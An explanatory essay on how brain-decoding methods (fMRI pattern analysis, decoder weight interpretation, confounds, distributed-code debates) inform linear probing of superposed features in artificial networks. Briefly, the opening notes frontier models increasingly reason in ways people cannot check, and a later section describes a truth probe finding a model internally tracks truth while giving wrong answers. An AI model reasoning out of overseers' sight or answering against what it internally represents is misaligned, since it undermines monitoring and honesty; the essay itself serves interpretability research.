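# What brain decoding teaches about reading superposed representations in neural networks

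## How brain scans and network activations are read

Brain decoding means predicting what a person sees, hears or does from a recording of their brain activity. The recording is usually a scan, and the prediction comes from a statistical model trained on other scans. Since about 2016, machine-learning researchers have applied nearly the same procedure to artificial neural networks, the layered mathematical systems behind image recognisers and chatbots. Neuroscientists had begun some fifteen years earlier, and they spent much of that time arguing over what their successes proved. Their argument matters for artificial networks partly because many of these networks appear to store more features (properties of the input) than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Reading networks' internal activity also matters more now because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems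 without writing out any reasoning that a person could check, as the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### What a scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood supply. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby vessels widen and fresh blood brings in more oxygen than the cells use. Blood with oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood without it, so the scanner registers the surplus as a slightly stronger signal. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal, or blood-oxygen signal for short. Early rodent work led researchers to guess that active regions would look darker in scans, but the first human experiments, which used visual and motor stimulation, found that they looked brighter (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer,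 2022, *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?*).

The fMRI signal is slow, peaking four to five seconds after neurons respond and taking roughly another ten seconds to settle, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. It is also coarse, because the smallest volumes the scanner measures, called voxels, are each a few millimetres across. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* compares a voxel to a grain of rice and estimates that a typical brain contains about 150,000. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a cube three millimetres on a side yields one number for the average activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. That number also partly reflects activity outside the voxel, because blood vessels cross voxel boundaries. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals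 from the eyes, the response to a very small stimulus spreads over about 3.5 millimetres.

Logothetis (2012) argues in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* that the fMRI signal mostly reflects the input reaching a brain area and the processing within it. A bright voxel therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its neurons are firing more and sending more output to other areas. The key evidence came from experiments that recorded electrical activity alongside the blood response. In some cases, the neurons had stopped firing altogether, but their input still varied with the stimulus and the blood response was no weaker.

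In the early years of fMRI, researchers mostly wanted to know where in the brain something happened. A volunteer would lie still for thirty seconds, perform a task for thirty seconds and lie still again, and the researchers would compare each voxel's signal during the task with its signal at rest. The standard version of this comparison is the general linear model. Suppose the volunteer looks at faces and houses. For voxel $v$, the model describes the signal at time $t$ as

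$$y_v(t) = \beta_v^{\text{face}} f(t) + \beta_v^{\text{house}} h(t) + \text{noise},$$

where $f(t)$ is the blood response one would expect if the voxel reacted to faces alone (the times at which faces appeared, delayed and smeared out), and $h(t)$ is the same for houses. Fitting the model gives two numbers per voxel. If $\beta_v^{\text{face}}$ is reliably larger than $\beta_v^{\text{house}}$, the voxel counts as "more active" for faces. The analyst then repeats the test for every other voxel, and the voxels that pass form the coloured blobs familiar from newspapers.

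Univariate analysis tests one measured quantity at a time, such as the signal in a single voxel or the average across a whole region. Researchers averaged because the signal in a single voxel is noisy and because, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, they long assumed that pooling many voxels would give the clearest reading.

### What a researcher can record from a network

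An artificial neuron is a number that the network computes by multiplying each value in the preceding layer by a stored weight, adding up the results and usually passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A layer is a collection of neurons, and an image recogniser is a stack of layers that turns pixels into labels such as "lion". A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer.

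A researcher can copy all of these values directly from the computer's memory, without the delay and blur that come from measuring activity through blood flow. Putting the same picture through the same network twice gives the same numbers, apart from trivial rounding. Keller and Eisenmann call this "perfect access", and no neuroscientist has anything close to it.

Researchers can read every activation in a network, but they don't always use them all. The first layers of Inception v3, an image recogniser from Google, hold a few million values for a single picture. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that a decoder for one such layer could take up several gigabytes, far more than the network itself, so they used a random subset of the values. For another network, they pooled the responses of each type of neuron over all positions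 in the picture, which discards where the neurons responded. Network researchers therefore also work with summaries, but they choose the summary themselves and can go back to the full record.

From here on, both kinds of recording are lists of numbers. If we measure 500 voxels in the visual cortex, or 500 neurons in a layer, one picture produces a list of 500 numbers, called the activation vector for that picture. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) explain in *Decoding the Brain* that this list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each measurement. As in two or three dimensions, similar lists are nearby points, and a flat boundary can divide the space in two.

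### An experiment with two kinds of picture

Suppose a volunteer in a scanner looks at 40 faces and 40 houses over eight runs, with five of each per run and short breaks between runs. This gives the researchers 80 labeled activation vectors, one for each picture. They can then use multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) to test whether the joint pattern across the voxels distinguishes faces from houses.

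The usual tool is a linear decoder. It gives every voxel a weight, multiplies each voxel's value by its weight, and adds everything up along with a constant:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Nx_N + b.$$

The decoder labels a scan "face" if $s$ is above zero and "house" if it is below. The constant $b$ sets the threshold that the weighted sum must pass. Suppose there are only three voxels, with weights of 2, −3 and 1, and the constant is −0.5. A scan with the values 1.4, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 2.8 − 1.8 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.4, so the decoder labels it a face. A scan with the values 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8 scores −1.2 and is labeled a house. The points where $s$ is exactly zero form the flat boundary between the two halves of the space.

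The second voxel may have a weight of −3 only because it helps cancel noise, even if it doesn't respond to houses. If two voxels share the same drift and only one of them responds to faces, subtracting the other leaves a cleaner signal. For this reason, Hebart, Görgen and Haynes (2015) warn in *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* that the weights of most decoders do not directly show where the decoded property is.

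During training, a computer program searches for weights that sort labelled examples correctly. Success on those examples means very little, because with 500 weights and only 80 scans, some choice of weights will sort the scans perfectly even if the labels are shuffled at random. So the researchers fit the weights on some of the scans, the training data, and count correct answers only on the rest, the test data.

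Scans are scarce, so researchers use cross-validation instead of reserving a fixed portion for testing. They train the decoder on seven runs, test it on the eighth, and repeat until each run has served once as the test, then average the eight results. *Dynamics of fMRI patterns reflect sub-second activation sequences* used this scheme on real scans, with pictures of cats, chairs, faces, houses and shoes. Researchers hold out whole runs instead of scattered pictures because the blood-oxygen signal changes so slowly that scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the volunteer was looking at. If neighbouring scans fell on both sides of the split, a decoder could use that resemblance to score better.

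The last ingredient is chance level, the score that guessing would earn, which is 50% for two equally frequent kinds of picture and 20% for five. A decoder has to beat chance by more than luck would explain. A coin tossed 80 times comes up heads at least 48 times in about one series out of twenty, so 48 correct answers out of 80 would be weak evidence, while 60 would be hard to attribute to luck. The standard is still modest, because in a large enough experiment a decoder that is right 60% of the time counts as a success, and researchers will report that they have decoded the category from the region.

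### The same procedure under two names

According to *MVPA-Light*, engineers had been classifying patterns of electrical activity from the scalp since at least the 1980s to let people control computers. Work with fMRI is usually dated to 2001, when James Haxby and colleagues reported that faces, houses and other categories evoke distinct distributed patterns in visual cortex. Trained decoders for scans followed in 2003 and 2005. By 2006 the approach had an established name and a widely cited review by Kenneth Norman and colleagues, and it became a mainstream tool within a few more years. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues added representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar responses in each.

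Several groups separately began applying the method to artificial networks in 2016. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, count four, including Alain and Bengio. Alain and Bengio called their decoders probes, a name still in use, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network at once, because each probe takes a reading at its layer without altering the network.

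To probe an image recogniser for faces and houses, a researcher would show it labelled pictures, record the activation vector at some layer for each, fit a weighted sum and a threshold on some of the pictures, and count correct answers on the rest. The scanner experiment follows the same steps and differs only in the source of the numbers. Ivanova and colleagues accordingly define a probe the same way for both fields, as a model trained to find the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of target properties that the researcher has defined independently of the system. Keller and Eisenmann call linear probes "essentially equivalent" to pattern analysis of scans. Held-out pictures are still necessary because a probe with millions of weights can fit meaningless labels, even though exact measurement removes scanner noise. Alain and Bengio caution that the probe's readings would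 then be worthless.

Exact measurement lets a researcher put a probe after every layer of a language model, and according to *LPASS* (2025) this is now the typical arrangement. Alain and Bengio had done much the same with ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A probe on the raw pixels chose the wrong category 99% of the time. The error rate was 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last, and it almost never rose from one block to the next.

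It is surprising that the probes did better at deeper layers. Each layer computes its values from the layer before it, so no layer can contain information about the picture that the pixels lacked. In the notation of information theory, if $X$ determines $Y$ and $Y$ determines $Z$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, meaning that $Z$ cannot reveal more about $X$ than $Y$ does. Alain and Bengio conclude that a linear probe measures how far the network has rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out, not how much information is present. A low score therefore does not show that a layer lacks the information.

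Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 experiment in which Lennart Bürger and colleagues gave true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, and trained a linear decoder on its activation vectors. After some preprocessing, the decoder told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12. Keller and Eisenmann take such results to mean that the model itself determines whether a statement is true by its middle layers, even when it goes on to produce a wrong answer. They may be right, but the 94% is the accuracy of a decoder that learned from correct labels, and it doesn't show whether anything in the later layers uses the same pattern. Neuroscientists have dealt with the same problem since they first decoded a scan, because they too must work out what a decoder's success shows about the brain or network that produced the pattern.

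## Activation and information

When a decoder beats chance on held-out scans, the patterns of activity in the two conditions must differ. An analysis of averages can detect only a change in level. A decoder can use several other kinds of difference, so Kriegeskorte and Bandettini (2007) urged researchers with detailed scans to analyse them for information instead of activation.

A voxel's activation for condition A relative to condition B is $\mu_A - \mu_B$, where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are its average signals in the two conditions. A region's activation is this difference averaged over its voxels. Researchers interpret a positive value as the region responding more to A than to B, and a negative value as it responding less.

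Information is any statistical dependence between the condition and the pattern. If $C$ stands for the condition and $X$ for the activation vector, the amount of information is

$$I(C;X) = H(C) - H(C\mid X),$$

where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the condition before anyone looks at the pattern (one bit, for two equally frequent conditions) and $H(C\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is zero only if the patterns have exactly the same distribution in both conditions, and it has no sign. A difference in level is one way for two distributions to differ, so activation always brings information with it. The reverse does not hold.

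Researchers rarely calculate this quantity directly, because a reliable estimate takes more data than most experiments provide. *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function* (Hebart and Baker, 2017) treats a decoder's accuracy as a substitute that gives a lower bound. For example, if a decoder is right 76% of the time in each of two equally frequent conditions, the pattern holds at least 0.2 bits of information about the condition, out of a possible 1 bit.

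### Two voxels with the same average

Suppose two voxels average (3, 1) when a volunteer looks at faces and (1, 3) when the volunteer looks at houses. The mean is 2 in both cases, so a researcher who averages over the region will find no difference between faces and houses, however many scans they collect.

A decoder can subtract the second voxel from the first. The score $x_1 - x_2$ averages 2 for faces and −2 for houses, so zero is the natural boundary. Suppose each voxel also has independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 2. Independent variances add even under subtraction, so the score has a noise variance of 4 + 4 = 8 and a standard deviation of about 2.83. The decoder errs when noise pushes the score across zero, which takes a deviation of more than 2/2.83 = 0.71 standard deviations in the wrong direction. This happens about 24% of the time, so the decoder is about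 76% accurate.

Either voxel alone would allow 69% accuracy, so a univariate test of each voxel would also find the effect, given enough scans. Averaging over the region destroyed the information here.

One formula covers this case and the next. Let $d$ be the difference vector, which lists how much each voxel's average differs between the conditions, here (2, −2). Let $\Sigma$ be the noise covariance, a table with each voxel's noise variance on the diagonal and, elsewhere, a number for how strongly the noise in each pair of voxels varies together. The squared separation of the two conditions is

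$$\Delta^2 = d^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,d.$$

The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to differences along directions in which the noise is large. If the noise is bell-shaped with the same covariance in both conditions, and the conditions are equally frequent, no decoder can beat a linear one with weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}d$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The separation is halved because the boundary runs midway between the two averages. In the example, $\Delta^2 = (2^2 + 2^2)/4 = 2$, so $\Delta$ is 1.41 and the accuracy is $\Phi(0.71)$, or 76%.

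The formula also shows why decoding accuracy is a poor measure of how strongly a region responds. If the researchers average four scans at a time before decoding, the noise in each voxel halves, $\Delta^2$ rises from 2 to 8, and accuracy rises to 92%, even though the brain's response has not changed. Hebart and Baker therefore advise against comparing accuracies between studies that used different analyses, and against dismissing a region because its accuracy is low.

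### A voxel that carries no signal

In the second example, the average of voxel 1 is higher by 1 for faces than for houses, while the average of voxel 2 is the same for both. Each voxel has a noise variance of 1, and the noise in the two voxels has a correlation of 0.8. A heartbeat that affects both voxels could cause this correlation.

Voxel 1 alone gives a separation of 1 and an accuracy of 69%. Voxel 2 alone gives an accuracy of 50%, and the two together give 80%.

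The gain comes from cancelling noise. Because the noise is correlated at 0.8, the best guess at the noise in voxel 1 is 0.8 times the noise in voxel 2. Subtracting that guess reduces the noise variance from 1 to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, a standard deviation of 0.6. The difference between faces and houses is still 1, since voxel 2 contributes nothing to it, so the separation becomes 1/0.6 = 1.67. The formula gives the same answer, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}d$ = (2.78, −2.22), which we can write as 1 and −0.8 because only their ratio matters.

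Shared noise can help or hurt decoding, depending on how the voxels respond. In the first example, if the noise of the two voxels correlated at 0.5, accuracy would rise from 76% to 84%, because the voxels respond in opposite directions and subtracting one from the other removes the noise they share. But if both voxels responded more strongly to faces, each by 2, the same correlation would lower accuracy from 76% to 72%, because subtraction would cancel the signal along with the noise.

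### Why weights do not show where information lies

If a researcher coloured a brain map by the size of the decoder's weights, voxel 2 would be nearly as bright as voxel 1. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained the general problem and proposed a correction in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their two-channel example, the channel without signal gets a positive weight twice as large as that of the channel with signal, so neither the size nor the sign of a weight reliably shows whether a channel carries signal. They imagine a surgeon who relies on such a map and removes the wrong tissue while missing the right tissue.

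Haufe and colleagues distinguish two lists of numbers that researchers tend to confuse. The weights form an extraction filter, which combines the channels to recover the signal. The activation pattern is how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A good filter both amplifies the signal and suppresses everything else, so no one can tell by looking at a single weight how much of it serves each purpose.

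The correction turns the filter into the pattern. For a decoder of one property, it multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w.$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ describes how the voxels vary together over all face and house scans. In the second example, voxel 1 has a variance of 1.25, because the alternation between faces and houses adds 0.25 to the noise variance of 1. Voxel 2 has a variance of 1, and the covariance between the two voxels is 0.8. The corrected value for voxel 1 is 1.25 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.61. For voxel 2 it is 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0, as it should be.

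Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data with a known signal pattern. On a square grid of 64 channels, they placed a weak signal in the upper and lower left corners and a much stronger distractor in the upper left and upper right. Over 100 simulated data sets, the raw weights of a standard linear decoder had a correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Two common variants that penalise large weights reached 0.65 and 0.76, but they too put large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across data sets that they would have passed a significance test. After correction, the correlations rose to between 0.96 and 0.99.

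Real recordings gave a similar result. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of a well-known brain rhythm from scalp recordings of a person resting in a parked car with closed eyes, then looked for the single source inside the head that best explained each one. The corrected patterns each fitted a single source almost perfectly, and these sources were in motor and visual areas that earlier work had linked to such rhythms. The raw weights fitted badly, and their estimated sources were as near the surface as the head model permitted. The analysis would have placed them in the skull or skin if the model had included those as candidate locations.

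For ordinary least-squares decoders, the corrected pattern is exactly the covariance of each channel with the label, which a researcher could compute one channel at a time without training a decoder. In the simulation, this univariate measure recovered the true pattern as well as the corrected decoders did. Pattern analysis can show that a region distinguishes two conditions when its average activity does not, but identifying which voxels carry the difference relies on something very close to the older univariate method.

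The corrected pattern is also only as good as the decoder. If the decoder leaves some noise in its output, the channels that carry that noise will also show up in the pattern. If two brain processes rise and fall together, neither the filter nor the pattern can separate them. Researchers still use the correction with these limits in mind. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, applies it to magnetic recordings from outside the head and keeps only the size of each value, because arbitrary choices in the analysis can flip the sign.

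### The direction of a probe

A linear probe on an artificial network is also a filter. Haufe and colleagues wrote for neuroscientists, but their derivation doesn't depend on where the data come from, and they apply it to any quantities computed from a recording. They add that nonlinear decoders are no easier to interpret.

Noise in this argument includes every process other than the one under study, so a network has noise even without the measurement error of a scan. For a probe that sorts true statements from false ones, noise includes the sentence's topic, length and language, and anything else that differs between inputs. If these make neurons' activations rise and fall together, the probe will use some neurons to cancel the noise in others.

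If the two voxels in the second example were neurons, the probe direction would be (1, −0.8), but changing only the property would move the activation vector along (1, 0), about 39 degrees away. A researcher who listed the neurons with the largest weights would wrongly include neuron 2. A researcher who mistook the probe direction for the feature's own direction and pushed the network's activity along it would lower neuron 2's activity, which changing the property never does.

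Under superposition, the best direction for reading a feature tends to differ from the direction the network uses to represent it. When a layer holds more features than neurons, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a change in one feature can change the readings of others. To read one feature cleanly, a probe has to tilt away from the directions of the features that interfere most. Haufe and colleagues describe the ideal filter as a compromise between pointing along the signal and being perpendicular to the strongest disturbances. The best direction for reading a feature therefore depends on which other features vary in the data, even if the network always represents the feature in the same way.

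### When noise becomes information

So far, "noise" has meant variation that the conditions do not explain, and "signal" has meant a difference in averages. Hebart and Baker argue that both words mean something different when researchers study information instead of activation, and that much of the confusion about decoding comes from keeping the old meanings.

In the older, activation-based view, a brain response is a true value plus error, and a bigger difference between conditions means the region is more involved. In the newer, information-based view, anything that helps to tell the conditions apart counts as information, whether it is a rise, a fall or something other than a change in level. *Multivariate Pattern Analysis and Brain Decoding*, a set of lecture slides by Hebart, illustrates the contrast with a region that responds to every fruit except oranges. On the activation view, the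 region is involved in processing every fruit but oranges. On the information view, it carries information about oranges, because the lack of a response distinguishes them from the other fruits.

Hebart and Baker describe a more extreme case, in which a region is active for faces, gratings, scrambled pictures and even an empty screen, and inactive only when an object appears. Judged by its activity, the region would represent everything except objects, yet nothing could be more informative about whether an object is there. Both descriptions fit the data. The second describes what an observer could infer, and Hebart and Baker say that their use of "information" does not imply that the region passes it on or that behaviour depends on it.

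A decoder can distinguish two categories even when a voxel's average response to them is the same. Suppose a voxel averages zero for both faces and houses, with a standard deviation of 1 for faces and 3 for houses. A decoder that answers "house" whenever the value exceeds 2 is right on 98% of the faces and 25% of the houses, or 61% overall. A nonlinear decoder that uses the distance from zero can reach 74%. In the older vocabulary, this difference in spread is noise, and a comparison of averages would correctly report no difference.

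Extra variability that comes from neurons may be a real property of how the region handles houses, but the variability may also come from the experiment. Hebart and Baker point out that a condition's values will scatter more widely when researchers estimate its response from fewer trials, or when a button press tends to follow it and blurs the estimate. A decoder can then perform above chance even though the brain responded to both conditions identically.

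A change in noise can also lower a decoder's accuracy when researchers train it in one setting and test it in another. They often take such a drop to mean that the brain represents the property differently in the second setting. The decoder from the second example, with weights of 1 and −0.8, was trained where the noise correlation was 0.8. If the correlation is −0.8 instead, voxel 1 still separates faces from houses by exactly 1, but subtracting voxel 2 now adds noise, and accuracy falls from 80% to 62%. A decoder retrained in the new setting would reach 80% again. Similarly, when a probe trained on one kind of text does worse on another, the feature may have kept its direction while the other features that occur with it have changed.

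### Effects that cancel across people

Most experiments combine results from many volunteers, and the two methods combine them differently. In a standard univariate analysis, each person contributes a signed difference, and the region passes the statistical test only if most people differ in the same direction. In a standard pattern analysis, each person contributes an accuracy, which will be above 50% whichever direction the difference runs.

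Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, argued that this lets in confounds, unwanted influences that vary with the condition, that the general linear model would have removed. Suppose twenty volunteers alternate between two tasks. Ten find the first task harder and ten the second, and the signal in some region rises by one standard deviation of the noise during whichever task the person finds harder. The average difference between tasks is zero, so the researchers conclude that difficulty played no role. But a decoder trained on each person separately reaches 69% accuracy in all twenty, and the group result looks like evidence that the region represents the task.

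The problem arises because the separation formula squares the difference vector, so +1 and −1 count the same. In a comment on the paper, Woolgar, Golland and Bode trace the problem to "directionless summary statistics".

Todd and colleagues found the effect in real scans of people doing two tasks that were equally difficult on average, as Neuroskeptic describes in *fMRI: More Voxels, More Problems?*, a blog post for *Discover* magazine. Pattern analysis found several areas whose activity predicted the task, but it no longer found them once Todd and colleagues controlled for each person's reaction times, a rough measure of how hard that person found each task. People may also differ in which of two stimuli they find more boring or pleasant, and a decoder can pick up those differences just as easily.

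This is strong evidence against concluding that a region represents the task because a decoder succeeded there, but not against decoding itself. The decoder really could predict the task from those areas, and Todd and colleagues object only to the further conclusion about representation. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) also describes the ambiguous source of a decoder's success as a fundamental limitation of decoding. Researchers don't have to discard the sign, because a pattern analysis can take direction into account, as Hebart and Baker note. For instance, it can test whether the difference between two patterns recurs from person to person.

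This particular problem does not arise for a researcher who probes a single network, because there is no group to average over. It would arise for someone who trained twenty networks, probed each separately and reported the mean accuracy. If an irrelevant property correlated positively with the label in half of the networks and negatively in the rest, the mean would hide this in the same way.

### One variable in many voxels

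Even without confounds, a decoder's success where averages and single-voxel tests fail does not show that a region uses a code in which several variables combine across voxels. Neuroskeptic's *fMRI: Can MVPA Really Help Crack The Neural Code?* summarises 2014 simulations by Tyler Davis and colleagues, in which every voxel in a region carried the same variable, but more strongly in some voxels than in others. Pattern tests succeeded, often where voxel-by-voxel tests failed.

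We can see why from the separation formula. Take $n$ voxels with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose that the difference between conditions averages $m$ over the voxels and varies from voxel to voxel with variance $\tau^2$. Then the squared separations are

$$\Delta^2_{\text{average}} = \frac{n\,m^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \Delta^2_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{n\,(m^2 + \tau^2)}{\sigma^2}.$$

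If all voxels respond equally, $\tau^2$ is zero and the pattern has no advantage over the regional average, but any unevenness gives it one. With 50 voxels, $m = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the regional average can reach 64% accuracy and the best weighted sum can reach 87%. A real decoder would fall somewhat short of 87% because it has to learn the weights from limited data. The whole gain comes from unequal sensitivity to a single variable. Voxels differ in blood supply and in how many neurons they contain, so every scan should show some unevenness.

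Davis and colleagues identified a further advantage of decoding that has little to do with how the brain encodes information. People vary in how strongly they respond overall, and this variation can hide effects in a voxel-by-voxel test across the group. A decoder is largely unaffected because it works within one person at a time and needs only reliable differences among that person's voxels.

Some researchers subtract the regional mean from each pattern before decoding, to rule out overall activation as the explanation. If the decoder still works, they conclude that it must be using something more. Hebart and Baker show that the subtraction usually fails to remove the effect of overall activation. Suppose two voxels respond to one variable, and the second is three times as sensitive as the first. If the variable is 2 for faces and 1 for houses, the patterns are (2, 6) and (1, 3). Subtracting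 the means, 4 and 2, leaves (−2, 2) and (−1, 1), which still differ. One alternative is to average the two patterns, which gives (1.5, 4.5), then scale that average to fit each condition and subtract it. In this example, nothing is left. But this method assumes that overall activation is all there is to explain, and one voxel that responds strongly to everything is enough to make it fail.

*Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* takes the more cautious course of reporting the ambiguity in its results. It used scans of people reading short stories, some of which called for inferences about causes. Decoders could distinguish kinds of story from activity in the brain's language and logic networks. But those networks had also responded more strongly overall to the stories without a causal link, and the paper warns that this difference in overall response may have driven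 the decoding.

A gain over the regional average is therefore good evidence that the voxels respond unequally, that they share noise which a weighted sum can cancel, or that the conditions differ in variability, but not of how many variables the region tracks or how it combines them. Davis and colleagues thought that fMRI could still address such questions, provided researchers first express a proposed code as an explicit model and then test it against the scans.

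In an artificial network, the average over a layer is seldom of interest, so the natural comparison is between a probe and the best single neuron. A probe that is more accurate than the best neuron does not necessarily show that several neurons share the property. In the second example, adding a neuron with no signal raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Multiplying the weights by the data covariance would identify that neuron, since its corrected value is zero. But even two neurons with large corrected values may only carry one variable at different strengths. A distributed code, in which each unit helps represent many items, is a stronger claim, and testing it requires the responses of the same units to many different items.

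## Distributed codes in the brain

When neuroscientists say that scans revealed distributed codes, they may mean any of four things: that information about a category, such as faces, is found in many places; that one place carries information about many categories; that single neurons respond to several things; or that the rest of the brain uses the whole pattern, so that weak responses shape what a person sees as well as strong ones.

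Scans give direct evidence on the two claims about places, but they reveal much less about single neurons because every voxel pools so many of them. Suppose that each neuron in a region responds either to faces alone or to houses alone, and that face neurons make up 60% of one voxel and 30% of the next. Faces then produce the pattern (60, 30) and houses produce (40, 70). Both voxels respond to both categories and help a decoder tell them apart, although each neuron responds to only one category.

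### Eight categories and six people

For *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues scanned six people as they looked at greyscale pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles, and at scrambled nonsense images. The researchers studied the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. Each person completed twelve runs, each with one 24-second block per category. The analysis included only the voxels whose responses differed reliably between categories.

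Haxby and colleagues did not train a decoder. They averaged the even-numbered runs and the odd-numbered runs separately, which gave two patterns for each category, and subtracted each voxel's mean response over all categories. Then they compared correlations. For categories A and B, an identification counted as correct if

$$r(A_{\text{even}}, A_{\text{odd}}) > r(A_{\text{even}}, B_{\text{odd}}),$$

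that is, if the pattern for A in one half of the data looked more like A than like B in the other half. Guessing would succeed half of the time. The patterns gave the right answer in 96% of comparisons, with no errors at all for faces, houses and scrambled pictures, and 90% for bottles, the hardest category. When a pattern had to match its own category better than all seven others at once, it did so in 83% of cases, against a chance level of 12.5%.

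These results alone are compatible with specialised areas. If one patch of cortex responds strongly to faces and another to houses, the whole pattern will distinguish faces from houses even if everything between the patches is noise. Haxby and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each pair of categories, leaving out every voxel that had responded most strongly to either one in either half of the data. This excluded about a third of the tissue, but accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%.

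Blurring could still explain that result, since a voxel beside the face patch picks up some of its signal. Haxby and colleagues also excluded all voxels that touched the removed ones. This left 42% of the voxels on average, and accuracy was still 92%. The voxels were at least 3.5 millimetres across, about as far as the response to a very small stimulus spreads in the primary visual cortex, so excluding the neighbouring voxels should have removed most of the leaked signal.

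Haxby and colleagues also ran the reverse test, using only the voxels that responded most to one category. They identified categories with 93% accuracy from the voxels that responded most to houses, and with 94% accuracy from those that responded most to small objects. The much smaller region that responded most to faces gave 83% accuracy, with better-than-chance results for every category except shoes. To check that the patterns reflected more than brightness or contrast, they reanalysed an older experiment with photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. Patterns for photographs matched patterns for drawings of the same category in 96% of comparisons, even without the voxels that responded most to the categories being compared.

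This is good evidence that information about each category extends well beyond the cortex that prefers it, and that cortex that prefers one category carries information about others. Haxby and colleagues went further and called weak responses "an integral part" of the representation. They argued by analogy with colour vision, where a strong response in red-green neurons signals red, but a small response in yellow-blue neurons determines whether the red looks more orange or more violet. A brain could use weak responses in this way, but the correlations show only that a researcher can use them.

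### The case for a face area

On the opposing view, the cortex contains a few areas devoted to particular categories. The main example is the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds much more to faces than to objects. Mona Spiridon and Nancy Kanwisher defended this view in 2002 with an experiment very like Haxby's. They too found category information spread widely across the visual cortex. Unlike Haxby, they also tested whether patterns would match when the two halves of the data came from different examples of each category, and accuracy hardly changed.

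For each category, Spiridon and Kanwisher picked the 30 voxels most selective for it, regardless of location. The face voxels discriminated faces better than they discriminated anything else. No other set had this advantage for its own category. Shoe voxels, for example, were no better with shoes than with other objects. Spiridon and Kanwisher took this as a sign that the face area contains neurons specialised for faces.

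Haxby's results and Spiridon and Kanwisher's seem to show opposite patterns, but they do not conflict because the two studies scored accuracy differently. In Haxby's face-preferring region, accuracy was 99% for houses and 94% for faces, but the figure for houses includes the easy comparison of houses with faces. Spiridon and Kanwisher left out comparisons with the preferred category when they scored the other categories.

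Electrodes have since provided more direct evidence of specialisation. *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal the Selectivity of a Human Face Area* describes recordings from neurons in a patch of human visual cortex that scans had identified as face-selective. Most of the neurons that responded to pictures responded far more strongly to faces than to objects, and did so quickly. *Neurophysiological Organization of the Middle Face Patch in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Aparicio, Issa and DiCarlo, 2016) reports that face-selective sites were far more common inside one macaque face patch than outside it. However, their density rose gradually towards the patch instead of jumping at a border.

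A region full of face-selective neurons can still carry information about shoes and houses, because a neuron that fires strongly to faces may also fire weakly to objects, and slightly more weakly to some than to others. In the human recordings, scrambled faces and objects that looked like faces also activated the neurons. Haxby's results are therefore compatible with the existence of a face area, as long as "face area" means that its neurons respond most strongly to faces, not that their activity carries information only about faces.

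### A network without a face module

Spiridon and Kanwisher's inference has a different weakness. They inferred a mechanism from a pattern of accuracies, and nobody can examine a brain directly to check whether that mechanism is there. In 2013, Cowell and Cottrell ran the same analyses on an artificial network they had built themselves, in *What Evidence Supports Special Processing for Faces*.

They used Haxby's own photographs, in six of the eight categories. Each picture first passes through filters for edges of various sizes and orientations, and a standard compression method reduces the 40,960 results to 20 numbers. These feed a square grid of between 1,600 and 4,900 units. During training, the unit that responds most strongly to a picture changes its weights to resemble that picture more closely, and nearby units change in the same direction by smaller amounts:

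$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\, e^{-(\text{dist}/G)^2}\,(a - w_j).$$

Here $a$ is the list of 20 numbers for the picture, $w_j$ is the list of weights for unit $j$, "dist" is that unit's distance from the most active unit, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $G$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Nearby units come to respond most strongly to similar pictures. The rule is the same for all pictures and doesn't use category labels.

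Cowell and Cottrell trained 100 of these networks and treated the units in the grid as voxels. The networks reproduced all of Haxby's findings. Mean accuracy was 85% both with all selective units and without the units that preferred either of the categories being compared. It was between 81% and 84% within the units that preferred faces, houses or small objects. The network has no noise, so the original scoring rule would have given 100% throughout. Cowell and Cottrell instead used a graded score that depends on how far the correlation within a category exceeds the correlation between categories. The absolute numbers are therefore not comparable with the brain's.

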